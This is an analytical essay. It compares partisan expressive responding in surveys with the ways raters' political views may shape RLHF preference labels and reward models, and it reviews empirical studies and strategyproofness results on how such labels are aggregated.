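Suppose Roy, a Republican, says unemployment rose under Biden even though he knows it fell. Prior and colleagues would call this good news for democracy, because he can still use what he knows when he votes.

Malka and Adelman dispute both halves of that argument. They accept that some people misreport, but they don't think the evidence shows that many people misreport on the most divisive subjects. The early studies asked mostly about economic and military statistics where the parties differed only mildly. When Peterson and Iyengar asked about subjects such as global warming and illegal voting, most of the gaps were between 30 and 50 percentage points, and payment reduced the gaps by only about a third. On COVID-19, payment did not reduce the gap at all. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, for example, asked people in April 2020 to predict the number of confirmed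 cases. Democrats predicted more cases than Republicans, with or without payment, and phone location data showed that people in Republican counties were social distancing less.

The COVID-19 results are good evidence of sincere disagreement. The results on other divisive subjects support Malka and Adelman less than the percentages suggest. Payment left more disagreement on these subjects than in the early studies, but it also removed more, since a third of a gap of 30 to 50 points is 10 to 17 points, which is as large as the entire gap in those studies.

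They also argue that Roy's private knowledge may make no difference to his vote. He denied the good news out of loyalty to the Republicans, and he will still be loyal when he votes. If he has to accept that unemployment fell, he can decide that the president had nothing to do with it. The political scientist Martin Bisgaard found that partisans often accepted economic news that was bad for their side, then changed their minds about how responsible the president was for the economy.

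Malka and Adelman also cite an experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews in which some participants earned money if their own answer to a political question was right. Others voted in groups and earned money only if a majority of the group was right. The partisan gap was about 5 percentage points when people decided alone and 13 when they voted. Malka and Adelman conclude that expressive answers become more common as a survey becomes more like an election.

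Bullock and colleagues' model predicts the same result. A single vote rarely decides what a group does, so a partisan answer costs the voter little in expected earnings, which has the same effect as a smaller payment. The experiment is good evidence that people vote expressively when their vote is unlikely to matter, but participants voted on facts, not candidates, so it can't show whether someone like Roy would ignore what he knows about unemployment when choosing a president.

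In a review of research on hostility between Democrats and Republicans, Iyengar and colleagues (2019) conclude that paying people to be honest may only produce "an expensive version of cheap talk". They argue that voting, much like answering an ordinary survey, is an expressive act that nobody pays people to get right. Unpaid answers about the economy also predict votes better than paid ones.

The weakest step in this argument is taking prediction as a sign of accuracy. If all voters had the same view of the economy, but Democrats and Republicans each gave the answer that suited their party, their unpaid answers would predict their votes almost perfectly, even though their views of the economy had no effect on how they voted. A question about which party they like would predict their votes just as well. For this reason, Bullock and colleagues, who first found the difference, took it as a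 warning about ordinary survey answers.

Unpaid answers are also worse at predicting some other behavior. *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending* (2015, with later data added) finds that people's economic expectations shifted sharply along party lines after the 2008 and 2016 elections, but records of household spending show no effect from these shifts. If people had acted on their survey answers, supporters of the winning party should have spent more.

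The spending records show that people's unpaid answers about the economy are a poor guide to what they will buy, but those answers may still be sincere. *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, a Bank of Canada paper, uses surveys spanning 12 US presidential elections since 1980. When the presidency changed parties, Democrats and Republicans switched places in how optimistic they were about the national economy, but there was no such switch in their expectations about their own finances and jobs. Someone who sincerely expects a national recession but feels secure in her own job has little reason to stop spending.

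In other cases, people do act on their politics at some cost. Bullock and Lenz describe a study of mutual fund managers who favored companies run by members of their own party, even though this lowered their returns. This fits Malka and Adelman's claim that partisan motives matter outside surveys. But the managers may have liked working with people who shared their politics, without holding any false belief about the companies.

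### Measuring belief or predicting behavior

Malka and Adelman argue that Trump supporters who say the 2020 election was stolen, but don't believe it, will probably act on the same loyalty that made them say so. Graham objects that an answer can predict behavior without being a valid measure of belief, so a poll that counts these supporters as believers is wrong even if they act just as believers would. The difference can matter in practice, because evidence about how officials counted the votes might change a believer's mind but can't correct a belief that someone never held.

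His argument assumes that people already have a belief for the survey to measure. That is reasonable for the inauguration photographs, but less so for unemployment, where many people work out an answer only when someone asks. If Roy remembers only bad news about Biden, he believes his answer when he gives it. A payment may make him search his memory more fairly than he would before an election. His paid answer would then be a better guide to what he has noticed about the economy, but his unpaid answer might be closer to the judgment he uses when he votes.

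Graham recognizes this problem, so he doesn't claim that paid answers are always better. He thinks the choice depends on what researchers want to know and why people give partisan answers. The paid answer is better for measuring how far party loyalty keeps people from taking in facts, whether they are misreporting or reasoning with bias, because both make their perceptions look more partisan than they are. To find out how voters judge the economy, researchers would need to know which of the two is happening. If Roy is misreporting, his paid answer is closer to his judgment. If he is reasoning toward the answer he likes, he may do the same on election day, and the payment would hide that bias.

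## How expression could enter a preference label and a reward model

Raters who compare chatbot replies, like people who answer surveys, usually earn the same whether or not they say what they believe. But the two tasks differ in some ways, and some of these differences should make partisan answers less common among raters.

### How a label differs from a survey answer

Unlike a factual survey question, a choice between two replies often has no correct answer. Sometimes it does, for example when only one reply gives the right dose of a medicine. But on political topics, both replies may be accurate and differ only in tone, emphasis or what they leave out.

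A partisan label takes less dishonesty than a partisan survey answer. A Trump voter who said the emptier inauguration photograph showed more people had to contradict what he saw. A rater can usually find a respectable reason to choose the reply that sounds like their side. One reply may be clearer and the other more complete, and the rater decides how to weigh those qualities. This should make misreporting rarer and congenial inference more common in labels than in surveys, although that is only a prediction.

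The label may also be the rater's only way to react to a reply's politics. A rater who finds a reply accurate but objectionable has nowhere else to complain, like a diner whose questionnaire covers only the food.

Raters are also workers, and a developer can drop them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 language model. The researchers generally turned away applicants who agreed with their judgments less than 75% of the time. Raters who expect such checks have a reason to hold back partisan labels. They may instead label according to their guess about what the company wants, much as someone paid for accuracy may report the official unemployment rate without believing it. In work also published in 2022, Anthropic's researchers did not screen raters for agreement and banned only a few whose data was very poor.

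Partisan expression should have little effect on the average label, because most prompts aren't political. Party loyalty is unlikely to affect which of two recipes a rater prefers, for example. But a reward model learns how to score political replies mainly from labels on political replies. If 2% of the prompts were political, a strong partisan lean in those labels would barely show up in the dataset as a whole, yet it could still affect how the chatbot discusses politics.

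### When one choice hardly affects the outcome

One label barely changes a model, just as one vote rarely changes an election. In their 1993 book *Democracy and Decision*, the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky argue that voters gain almost nothing from which way they vote, so motives unrelated to the result can determine their choice. Reason's *The Booth and Consequences* illustrates this with fans cheering for a college football team.

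Suppose a tax measure would cost a voter $1,000, and she has a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote. Voting for the measure costs her, on average, a tenth of a cent. If the satisfaction of supporting it is worth even one cent to her, she votes for it. If the decision were hers alone, she would have to value that satisfaction at more than $1,000 to choose the measure.

Hamlin and Jennings (2011), in *Expressive Political Behaviour*, make the same point with the example of a committee. One member prefers X for its results but Y for what it expresses. If she decides alone, she weighs both and could choose either. As the committee grows, her vote has less effect on the outcome, and beyond some size she chooses Y.

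One rater's label, like one vote in a very large committee, has little effect on the outcome. Suppose 1,000 raters compare the same two replies and split evenly. If one of them switches from B to A, A's share rises by 0.1 percentage points, and the difference between the two rewards changes by about 0.004. The rater may never use the chatbot and would be unlikely to notice the change, so even a slight wish to support their own side could decide which label they give.

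Robbett and Matthews (2018) found in *Partisan bias and expressive voting* that people give more partisan answers when they vote in a group than when they decide alone, which is some evidence for this argument, though not from raters. But the difference nearly disappeared when they asked more than 600 Americans about COVID-19 in spring 2020 (*Democrats and Republicans disagree about Covid-19 facts*, Nieman Lab, 2020). One question was how many tests the United States had carried out per million people, at a time when Italy had carried out about 3,000. Voters in groups of nine earned a bonus if at least five of them were right. Among Republicans, 34.2% of those who voted and 33.7% of those who decided alone said incorrectly that the United States had matched or exceeded Italy's rate.

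Those Republicans apparently believed their answer, so it made no difference how much their choice counted. The same should hold for preference labels, where low stakes can lead raters to choose a reply expressively only if they see some reason to prefer the other one.

The comparison with voting is also limited because the meaning of a rater's choice is less obvious than the meaning of a vote. Hamlin and Jennings define an expressive benefit as one that comes from what an act means. A ballot names the candidates and usually their parties, but chatbot replies have no party names, so a rater has to notice that one sounds like their side before choosing it can feel like support.

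A rater might also lose future work over a label that fails a quality check, whereas a voter can't lose her job over her vote. No rater has much influence on the whole model, but a single rater may be the only person who compares a particular pair of responses, which could make the choice feel more consequential than a vote.

Low stakes can also make people careless rather than partisan. Robbett and Matthews found that voters mostly chose to stay uninformed when they had to pay for information. A rater with nothing at stake may likewise skim both replies and pick the longer one. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), Dai and Fleisig suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than raters with an agenda.

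Expressive choices need not be partisan either. Brennan and Lomasky expected voting to encourage extremes "both altruistic and malicious" because voters give up almost nothing by expressing themselves, in a passage that DBx (2019) reproduces in *Quotation of the Day*. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014) makes the related point that self-interest should matter less in voting than in shopping, where a person's choice usually decides what they get. A rater might therefore prefer the reply that urges a user to give to charity, though she would ignore that advice herself. Whether that makes the label worse depends on what the developer wanted to know.

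### Five explanations for one label

Suppose a user asks what would happen if Congress raised the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. Reply A argues that the raise would help millions of low-paid workers and mentions possible job losses in half a sentence. Reply B describes both the higher pay and the risk to jobs, and explains why economists disagree about the size of that risk. Raters are asked which reply is more helpful. Maya, a hypothetical Democratic rater, chooses A. More Democrats than Republicans make the same choice.

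Maya may sincerely like A better. She cares about low-paid workers, and she wants a chatbot to take their side when someone asks about wages. She would choose A for her own use and recommend it to a friend.

Or Maya may understand the question differently from other raters. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Maya might think a helpful reply reaches a conclusion, while a Republican rater thinks it covers the objections. "Harmful" is just as open to interpretation. One rater may think it harmful to play down job losses, and another to discourage a raise that people need. Asking the same rater twice won't reveal the problem, because she may apply her own reading consistently.

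A third possibility is congenial inference. Maya intends to judge the replies by the same standard as everyone else, but she skims A and reads B's paragraph about job losses closely, looking for mistakes. She finds a clumsy sentence in B and concludes that A is better. If A had argued against the raise, she would have noticed what it left out.

She may also be misreporting. She can see that B is more helpful in the sense the instructions intended, but she clicks on A because choosing B would feel like siding with people who oppose the raise.

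Finally, Maya may be labeling strategically. She thinks B is the better reply, but she knows that developers train chatbots on these labels, and she wants this chatbot to argue for a higher minimum wage.

| Explanation | Which reply does Maya think is better? | Would she still choose A if she knew the developer would delete the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere taste | A | Yes |
| Different reading of "helpful" | A | Yes |
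| Congenial inference | A, at that moment | Yes |
| Misreporting | B | Yes, if she chooses A for her own satisfaction |
| Strategic labeling | B | No |

All five produce the same record in the dataset, and several could apply at once. When stakes are low, people lose little by misreporting what they believe, but they also lose little by congenial inference. Hamlin and Jennings describe a distinction that the economist Bryan Caplan draws between two kinds of voters who support a policy that feels good but doesn't work. Expressive voters know that it doesn't work, while the voters he calls "rationally irrational" believe that it does, because a comforting belief does them almost no harm when their vote won't change the result. Maya likewise has little to lose by believing that A is better.

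Asking raters about themselves may help rule out some explanations for their labels, but it won't settle which one is right. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had 30 crowd workers judge the fairness of short texts and say which parts of their identity or background had mattered. The answers changed with the text, which suggests that a fixed list of a rater's characteristics misses much of what matters. But the task encouraged people to look for such influences, so they may have reported some that played no part in their judgment. Even a rater who correctly names her politics may not know whether they affected her taste, her reading of the word "fair" or how carefully she read.

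### Labeling to steer the model

Strategic labeling differs most from the other explanations because it depends on how the developer combines the labels. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a rater who thinks a reply deserves a 3 and suspects that two others will give it a 6. If she honestly gives it a 3, the average is 5. If she gives it a 1, the average falls to about 4.3, which is closer to her view. If the developer used the median instead, the result would be 6 either way, and she would gain nothing by lying.

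Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied the same problem for comparisons. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. They proved that two existing methods designed for raters with diverse preferences are not strategyproof. In the worst case, one strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, a rater who disagrees strongly with everyone else pretends to care about a feature of the replies that matters to nobody, including her. When the method accommodates this invented preference, it produces a model that suits her.

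Protecting against this can make the model worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where k is the number of raters. This is because a method nobody can manipulate may have to follow one rater regardless of the others, or consider only two possible outcomes. Under stronger assumptions, their method of estimating each rater's preferences separately and taking a median is approximately strategyproof, and it approaches the best possible model as the numbers of raters and labels grow.

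In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring result about the standard practice of pooling all labels without regard to who gave them. In their mathematical model, the trained system has the same average effect as one that picks a random rater for each prompt and follows that rater's choice. If honest raters always choose the reply they prefer, so that a label doesn't show how strongly they prefer it, then no rater can gain by lying, because a false label only makes the system more likely to give the reply that the rater likes less.

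Real raters are less consistent than that, which leaves some room to exaggerate. A rater with a slight preference for A might choose A in 55 of 100 similar comparisons and B in the other 45, a margin of 10. If she chooses A every time, the margin is 100, and her choices have ten times as much influence as honest ones would.

The reassuring result also assumes that the system will choose between the same replies that the raters compared. A real chatbot can write any reply, so the reward model has to score all possible replies on one scale. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard training implicitly follows the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. That work also shows that this can give raters a reason to misreport. Suppose Maya compares B with C, a bad reply that neither side likes. If she chooses C, she lowers B's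 reward, which helps A. Someone who only wanted to show support for a higher minimum wage would be unlikely to choose C, since C doesn't support it.

These mathematical results show what a determined rater could do, but not that anyone does it. The expressive voting argument suggests that few people would. If one label hardly affects the model, a rater loses almost nothing by expressing a view but also gains little by labeling strategically. Strategic labeling makes more sense for a rater who supplies a large share of the labels, or for a group that coordinates.

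### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose many raters compare A and B. The log-odds of choosing A are the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), where P is the probability that a rater chooses A. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this equals A's reward minus B's. Let the log-odds be

−0.3 + 1 for raters on A's side

−0.3 − 1 for raters on the other side

The −0.3 is A's quality advantage, which is negative because A is the slightly worse reply. If raters judged on quality alone, 43% would choose A. The extra 1 or −1 is the effect of the rater's politics, which for now is purely expressive.

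Raters on A's side then have log-odds of 0.7 and choose A 67% of the time. The others have log-odds of −1.3 and choose it 21% of the time. If 70% of the pool is on A's side, the share of labels that favor A is

0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.53

So 53% of the labels favor A, the worse reply. A reward model that fits these labels gives A a reward 0.13 higher than B's, although B's quality is 0.3 higher. The table compares this pool with others.

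| Pool | Labels for A | A's reward minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| No expression | 43% | −0.30 |
| 70% on A's side | 53% | +0.13 |
| 50% on each side | 44% | −0.24 |
| 50% on each side, but only A's side expresses | 55% | +0.19 |

More labels from the same pool would not correct the mistake. With 100 labels, the share for A could easily fall below half by chance. With 10,000, it would almost certainly be close to 53%, and the developer would be more confident in the wrong answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this point about raters who work under stress. Influences that push raters in different directions tend to average out, but a persistent push in one direction remains however many labels the developer collects. The same arithmetic applies to politics. They propose ways to test for the effect of stress but don't claim to have found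 it.

The last stage of training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behavior. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving too far from its earlier behavior. In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of writing A over B by exp(d/β), where d is A's reward minus B's and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model at first writes A and B equally often. When it writes one of the two after training, it would choose A 78% of the time with the reward difference of +0.13, but only 5% of the time with the true quality difference of −0.3.

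A balanced pool correctly favors B but understates how much better it is. The two sides' expression cancels in log-odds but not exactly when their choices are averaged as percentages, so B's lead in log-odds shrinks from 0.30 to 0.24. Stronger expression shrinks the lead further. If the effect of politics were 3 instead of 1, a balanced pool would choose A 49% of the time.

Recruiting equal numbers of raters from each party also fails to balance expression if one side expresses more than the other, as the last row of the table shows. This is a realistic concern, since Robbett and Matthews found Republicans more expressive than Democrats in their 2018 experiment.

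Now suppose the extra term is sincere taste, so raters on A's side find A better by 0.7 and the others find it worse by 1.3. Every percentage stays the same. If 0.7 and 1.3 measure how much each person cares, A's average advantage in the 70% pool is 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 1.3, or 0.10, so A is the better reply for this group overall, whereas B is better for everyone when the labels are purely expressive.

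Balancing the pool could therefore be a mistake. If 70% of the chatbot's users are also on A's side and their taste is sincere, a balanced pool would train the chatbot to give the reply that suits its users less well on average. The developer can't tell from the labels alone which situation applies.

### Which labels a developer should keep

Even if the developer knew why Maya chose A, whether to keep her label would depend on what labels are for. Coyne describes three roles for raters. They may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to check. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system behaves, as part of a group that represents the public.

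InstructGPT's researchers chose to have raters apply the researchers' judgment, and they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A developer with this aim would treat even Maya's sincere taste as an error if it differed from the developer's. If a rater interprets "helpful" differently from the developer, the instructions need work.

A developer who wants evidence of quality needs to know which reply is more accurate and complete. Sincere taste, misreporting and strategic labeling all make this harder to learn from labels. Congenial inference is at least an attempt to judge accuracy and completeness, but a biased one. Pooling many raters' judgments works well when each rater is a little better than chance and they make different mistakes, but raters who share a party are likely to share some mistakes.

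If the developer wants evidence of what people prefer, the labels should measure Maya's sincere taste, provided the raters resemble the people the chatbot will serve. Her misreported label is still misleading, because she prefers B by the standard she was asked to use. Strategic labels are misleading for the same reason.

Coyne recommends giving raters authority over political controversies, where reasonable people disagree and there is no agreed standard for deciding who is right. A rater's sincere taste then counts as a legitimate vote. A different reading of "harmful" might also count, since a group with authority may help decide, within reason, what the word should cover.

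Expressive labels are a harder case. Election officials count votes cast out of party loyalty like any others, and Hamlin and Jennings argue that a person's expressive preferences are no less truly theirs than their preferences about results. A developer who treats labels as votes would need a good reason to discard Maya's. One reason is that voters know they are choosing a government, whereas Maya may not have realized that her label would influence how a chatbot talks about wages. Her instructions were only to pick the more helpful reply. The developer could ask her directly how the chatbot should behave. If she still chose A, the developer would have much less reason to call her label misreporting.

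Treating labels as votes also changes which strategic labeling is wrong. A vote is supposed to influence the result, so Maya does nothing wrong if she chooses A to make the chatbot favor a higher minimum wage. But if she ranks B below a reply she knows is bad, she takes influence away from raters who answer honestly.

A group can have authority over how a chatbot handles political questions without having authority over the facts. Coyne, for example, would let a representative group decide whether a chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. But the question of who won has a correct answer, and if the group could also decide what it was, enough loyal partisans could vote for a false one. Coyne treats factual accuracy as a matter of evidence and recommends collecting separate labels for the two kinds of question.

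A single label often has to serve several of these purposes. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that raters could not tell from these instructions whether to apply the company's standards, their community's or their own. One rater may then choose the minimum wage reply she likes while another chooses the one he thinks the company wants, and the reward model treats both choices as the same kind of preference.

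## What rating data show about raters' politics

If raters' politics affect their labels, liberals and conservatives should sometimes label the same chatbot reply differently. Researchers have found such differences, most of them small, in several sets of ratings. A difference alone fits any of the five explanations for Maya's choice of the minimum wage reply. What else we can learn from each study depends on its design.

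### Ratings from liberals and conservatives

Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2026). Each person read five prompts with a chatbot's replies and rated how far they agreed that each reply was toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful. This produced 5,475 ratings on each scale and 27,375 in all.

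All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as one about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The replies came from a small open model without safety filters, so some were offensive too. About 54% of participants placed themselves on the liberal side and 19% on the conservative side.

Ali and colleagues estimated how politics related to the ratings among people of the same country, gender, age group and ethnicity. The table compares conservatives with liberals.

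| Scale | Conservatives' odds of agreeing, relative to liberals' | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1.28 | 0.006 |
| Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 0.01 |
| Stereotyped | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Helpful | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Toxic | 0.94 | 0.50 |

If half of liberals agree that a reply is sensitive, their odds of agreeing are 1 to 1. Conservatives' odds would then be 1.28 to 1, so about 56% of them would agree.

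The paper's abstract says that conservatives rated replies 27.9% higher on emotional awareness, but that figure is for sensitivity. The results section gives 27% for emotional awareness, and the full tables in an extended version of the paper (2025) confirm both figures. "Higher" is also misleading, because 27.9% is an increase in the odds, which comes to six percentage points in the example above.

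These two results are not very secure. The tables compare conservatives and centrists with liberals on five scales, for a total of ten comparisons. A strict correction for ten comparisons would require a p-value below 0.005, and neither result meets that threshold. The results on the other three scales don't rule out a political difference either. On helpfulness, the scale closest to an ordinary preference label, the data are compatible with a difference in odds of up to about 20% in either direction.

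The pattern does count against the explanation that conservatives just agreed more readily with whatever a survey asked. If they had, they would also have called more replies toxic.

The pattern's implications for expressive responding are less clear. Raters who wanted to take a side in arguments about gender could do so most easily through their ratings of toxicity and stereotyping, and conservatives and liberals gave similar ratings on those two scales. But the replies did not all lean the same way, so conservatives might have rated some generously and others harshly, and these differences would cancel out in the average.

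Ali and colleagues' data could help to check whether raters favor their own side. In one of the five conditions used to produce the replies, the researchers told the model to answer "as someone who votes for the Republican party". If raters do favor their own side, conservatives should have rated those replies especially generously. The regression allows average ratings to differ between the conditions but doesn't test whether liberals and conservatives reacted differently to them. Even if they did, the difference could come from sincere taste.

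The study can't rule out most of the other explanations. Participants first read a definition of each scale, which should have limited differences in how they understood the words. Still, the definition of sensitivity mentions "thoughtful, encouraging, and open responses", and people can disagree about what is thoughtful. Strategic labeling is also possible, because the researchers told all participants that their answers would help train future language models. Without a comparison group that wasn't told this, we can't tell whether knowing it affected their ratings.

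Politics was not the strongest influence on the ratings. Black participants' odds of calling a reply sensitive were 58% higher than White participants', and men's odds of calling one toxic were 18% lower than women's. Party loyalty probably doesn't explain either difference. People with different experiences evidently judge the same reply differently even when they aren't trying to support a political side. Different experiences may also fully explain the gap between liberals and conservatives here.

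### Models trained on one side's ratings

Ali and colleagues also tested whether these differences carry over into trained models. They trained two copies of each of seven language models, one on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and the other on an equal number of conservatives' ratings. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model toward higher-rated replies without a separate reward model. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged whether the trained models' replies were emotionally aware.

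The copies trained on liberals' ratings passed this test about 5 percentage points more often (p = 0.010), even though conservatives had given higher ratings for emotional awareness. The training relies on which of two replies got the higher rating, so if a group rated every reply one step higher, the comparisons should stay the same. The two groups must have differed in which replies they rated higher, or in how reliably they did so.

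Differences in reliability could explain part of this gap, because a model learns less from noisy ratings. Conservatives agreed with one another slightly less than liberals did about toxicity (0.33 against 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If the same was true of emotional awareness, the copies trained on conservatives' ratings may have learned less. The results by race make this explanation less convincing, because copies trained on White participants' ratings also scored about 5 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings, even though Black participants agreed with one another more about toxicity.

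The choice of judge may also matter, because GPT-4o-mini could judge emotional awareness more like the liberal raters do. It agreed with two human experts on about 85% of judgments in a set of 50 replies, but that doesn't show whether conservatives would have agreed with it.

Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness were not detectably more or less toxic than models trained on conservatives' ratings (p = 0.50). This result gives no sign that the models picked up a broader outlook from their raters, but toxicity is a poor test of political outlook. The experiment is better evidence that a modest difference between groups of raters can carry over to the trained model, whatever caused the difference.

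### Judging whether an answer is slanted

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked raters directly about politics. They put 30 political questions, including whether the United States should keep the death penalty, to 24 language models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans compared the answers head to head and judged their slant, without seeing which models had written them. They made 180,126 judgments, or about 18 each.

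*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall repeated the study with models released by late summer 2025, and Hall describes the results in *AI's Political Architecture*. Even Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models compared.

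Many Democrats called liberal answers slanted. Simple cheerleading doesn't predict this, because people trust fair answers more, so a Democrat who wants to help her side has a reason to call a liberal answer fair. The simplest explanation is that these Democrats noticed a slant and reported it.

That explanation assumes that "fair" is the congenial answer, which isn't certain. Some Democrats may enjoy saying that a capable AI agrees with them. Researchers would first have to find out which answer to a question about slant flatters which party, whereas everyone already knows this for a question about unemployment under Reagan.

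The Republicans' answers fit cheerleading better. Many Republicans complain that technology companies favor the left, so a Republican may like saying that an answer leans left, and may exaggerate how far. But sincere judgments could produce the same gap. If people treat their own views as the middle, Republicans will see liberal answers as further left than Democrats do.

Hiding the models' names removed one opportunity for expressive responding. Elon Musk promotes his company's model, Grok, as an alternative to "woke" AI, yet people in the later study rated it the most left-leaning model. If they had known which answers came from Grok, some might have rated them according to their opinion of Musk. Names affect how people label political text. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes work by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, who found that people coding political statements used party labels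 as a shortcut.

Raters' judgments of slant also don't show which reply they would choose. A rater can see that an answer leans left and like it for that reason, or find an answer balanced but useless.

The study's quality ratings more closely resemble preference labels. Hall reports that Democrats rated Democratic-slanted answers higher than Republicans and independents did, and that Republicans did the same for Republican-slanted answers. This partisan gap could come from either taste or expression. But all three groups rated unslanted answers much higher than answers slanted either way. Unlike Maya, the average Democrat apparently prefers a balanced reply to one that argues for the Democratic side.

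Some of this preference for balance may be circular, because people often see views they share as neutral, and a rater may call an answer unslanted because they like it. Another part of the research largely avoids this problem by changing the answers themselves. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed models to take a neutral stance, people found the new answers less biased and of higher quality, according to Harrison. The higher ratings therefore can't just reflect which answers people chose to call neutral.

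Asking raters about slant may also have made their quality ratings less expressive than ordinary preference labels, because raters who could call an answer biased had less reason to show their objection by lowering its quality rating.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Another way to find out what labels measure is to check whether people score similar items similarly. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, not AI outputs. The researchers paired similar items scored by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a roughly 100-point scale.

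| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 19.9% | 35.7% |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

In PRISM, the 19.9% describes the pairs as a whole, while the 56.4% describes the typical rater, who may have had only a few pairs to be inconsistent about. The two percentages presumably differ so much because a few mostly consistent raters supplied many of the pairs.

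Many of the contradictions in the ratings have nothing to do with politics. One PRISM rater saw the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater gave clearly different scores to identical replies. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, mostly because there was nothing in the content to have an opinion about.

One of the 44 cases was openly political. A chatbot had agreed that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person, and the same rater scored its reply 63 one time and 85 another. Ghafouri and colleagues think this rater had a real but unsettled view. Someone using the score to show which side they were on would more likely have given a high or low score both times, but a single case is weak evidence about raters in general.

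In PluriHarms, the wording of a request had a large effect on its harm score. One person gave the maximum score to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Among pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of scores differed by more than 30 points.

When Ghafouri and colleagues left out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. Raters who contradicted themselves less often than the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest.

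This shows that the choice of raters can change the result, but it doesn't show which verdicts are correct. Removing people from a small group will flip some close verdicts by chance. The link between consistency and severity may also come partly from the scale, because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to contradict herself.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether they could predict who would be inconsistent, but demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained little or none of the variation. Developers therefore can't avoid inconsistent labels by screening raters for these traits, and there is no sign that liberals or conservatives are much less reliable than others.

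Given this result, ideology could still have a large effect on the labels themselves, because a rater who is loyal to her political side can be perfectly consistent. If Maya always chooses the reply that argues for a higher minimum wage, she will pass every repeat test, even if she thinks the other reply is better each time.

Removing inconsistent raters can give more influence to those who answer out of loyalty to their side. Suppose 20 of 100 raters always choose reply A because it sounds like their side, while the other 80 have no opinion and pick at random. A gets 60% of the labels. The developer then asks everyone twice and drops the raters who change their answer, about 40 of the 80. All 20 loyal raters remain in a pool of 60, and A's share rises to 67%. The check removed only people without an opinion, as intended, but it made the loyal raters' bias harder to see.

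### Labels for posts and images

Researchers have studied raters' politics more often with social media posts than with chatbot replies. In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to decide whether posts were political. The posts came from accounts that Twitter had linked to a Russian disinformation campaign. Some accounts targeted liberals, some targeted conservatives, and others shared news.

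Two members of the team had already classified the posts to create an answer key. They agreed on about 91% of posts in their second round of practice coding. Each worker then judged ten posts, and the researchers led the workers to believe they were moderating a real website that was banning all political content.

Workers' political views sometimes made them worse at recognizing political posts, and some kinds of political content were harder for the crowd to label correctly. Combining judgments from workers with different views gave the best results, although Thebault-Spieker and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

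Taste is a less natural explanation here than with preference labels, because a worker can dislike a post and still recognize that it is political. A more serious possibility is that workers read the question differently. The experiment partly addressed this by asking some workers only "Is this political?" and having others apply Twitter's written policy. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues conclude that giving workers a specific policy may help, but that the benefit may depend on the workers' own politics. This suggests that people understand "political" differently when nobody defines it.

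The supposed ban on political content gave workers a stronger reason to label strategically than most raters have. A worker could protect a post she agreed with by labeling it non-political. Because all the workers were told about the ban, the experiment can't separate this motive from an honest failure to notice politics in posts they agreed with.

Other studies find links between politics and labels that are harder to explain by loyalty. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that conservative raters judged posts in African American English to be more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. Another study in the same paper used a wider range of workers, and conservatives again gave somewhat higher ratings for racism but not for offensiveness. Ali and colleagues found no political difference in toxicity ratings, so a link that appears with one kind of text may not appear with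 another.

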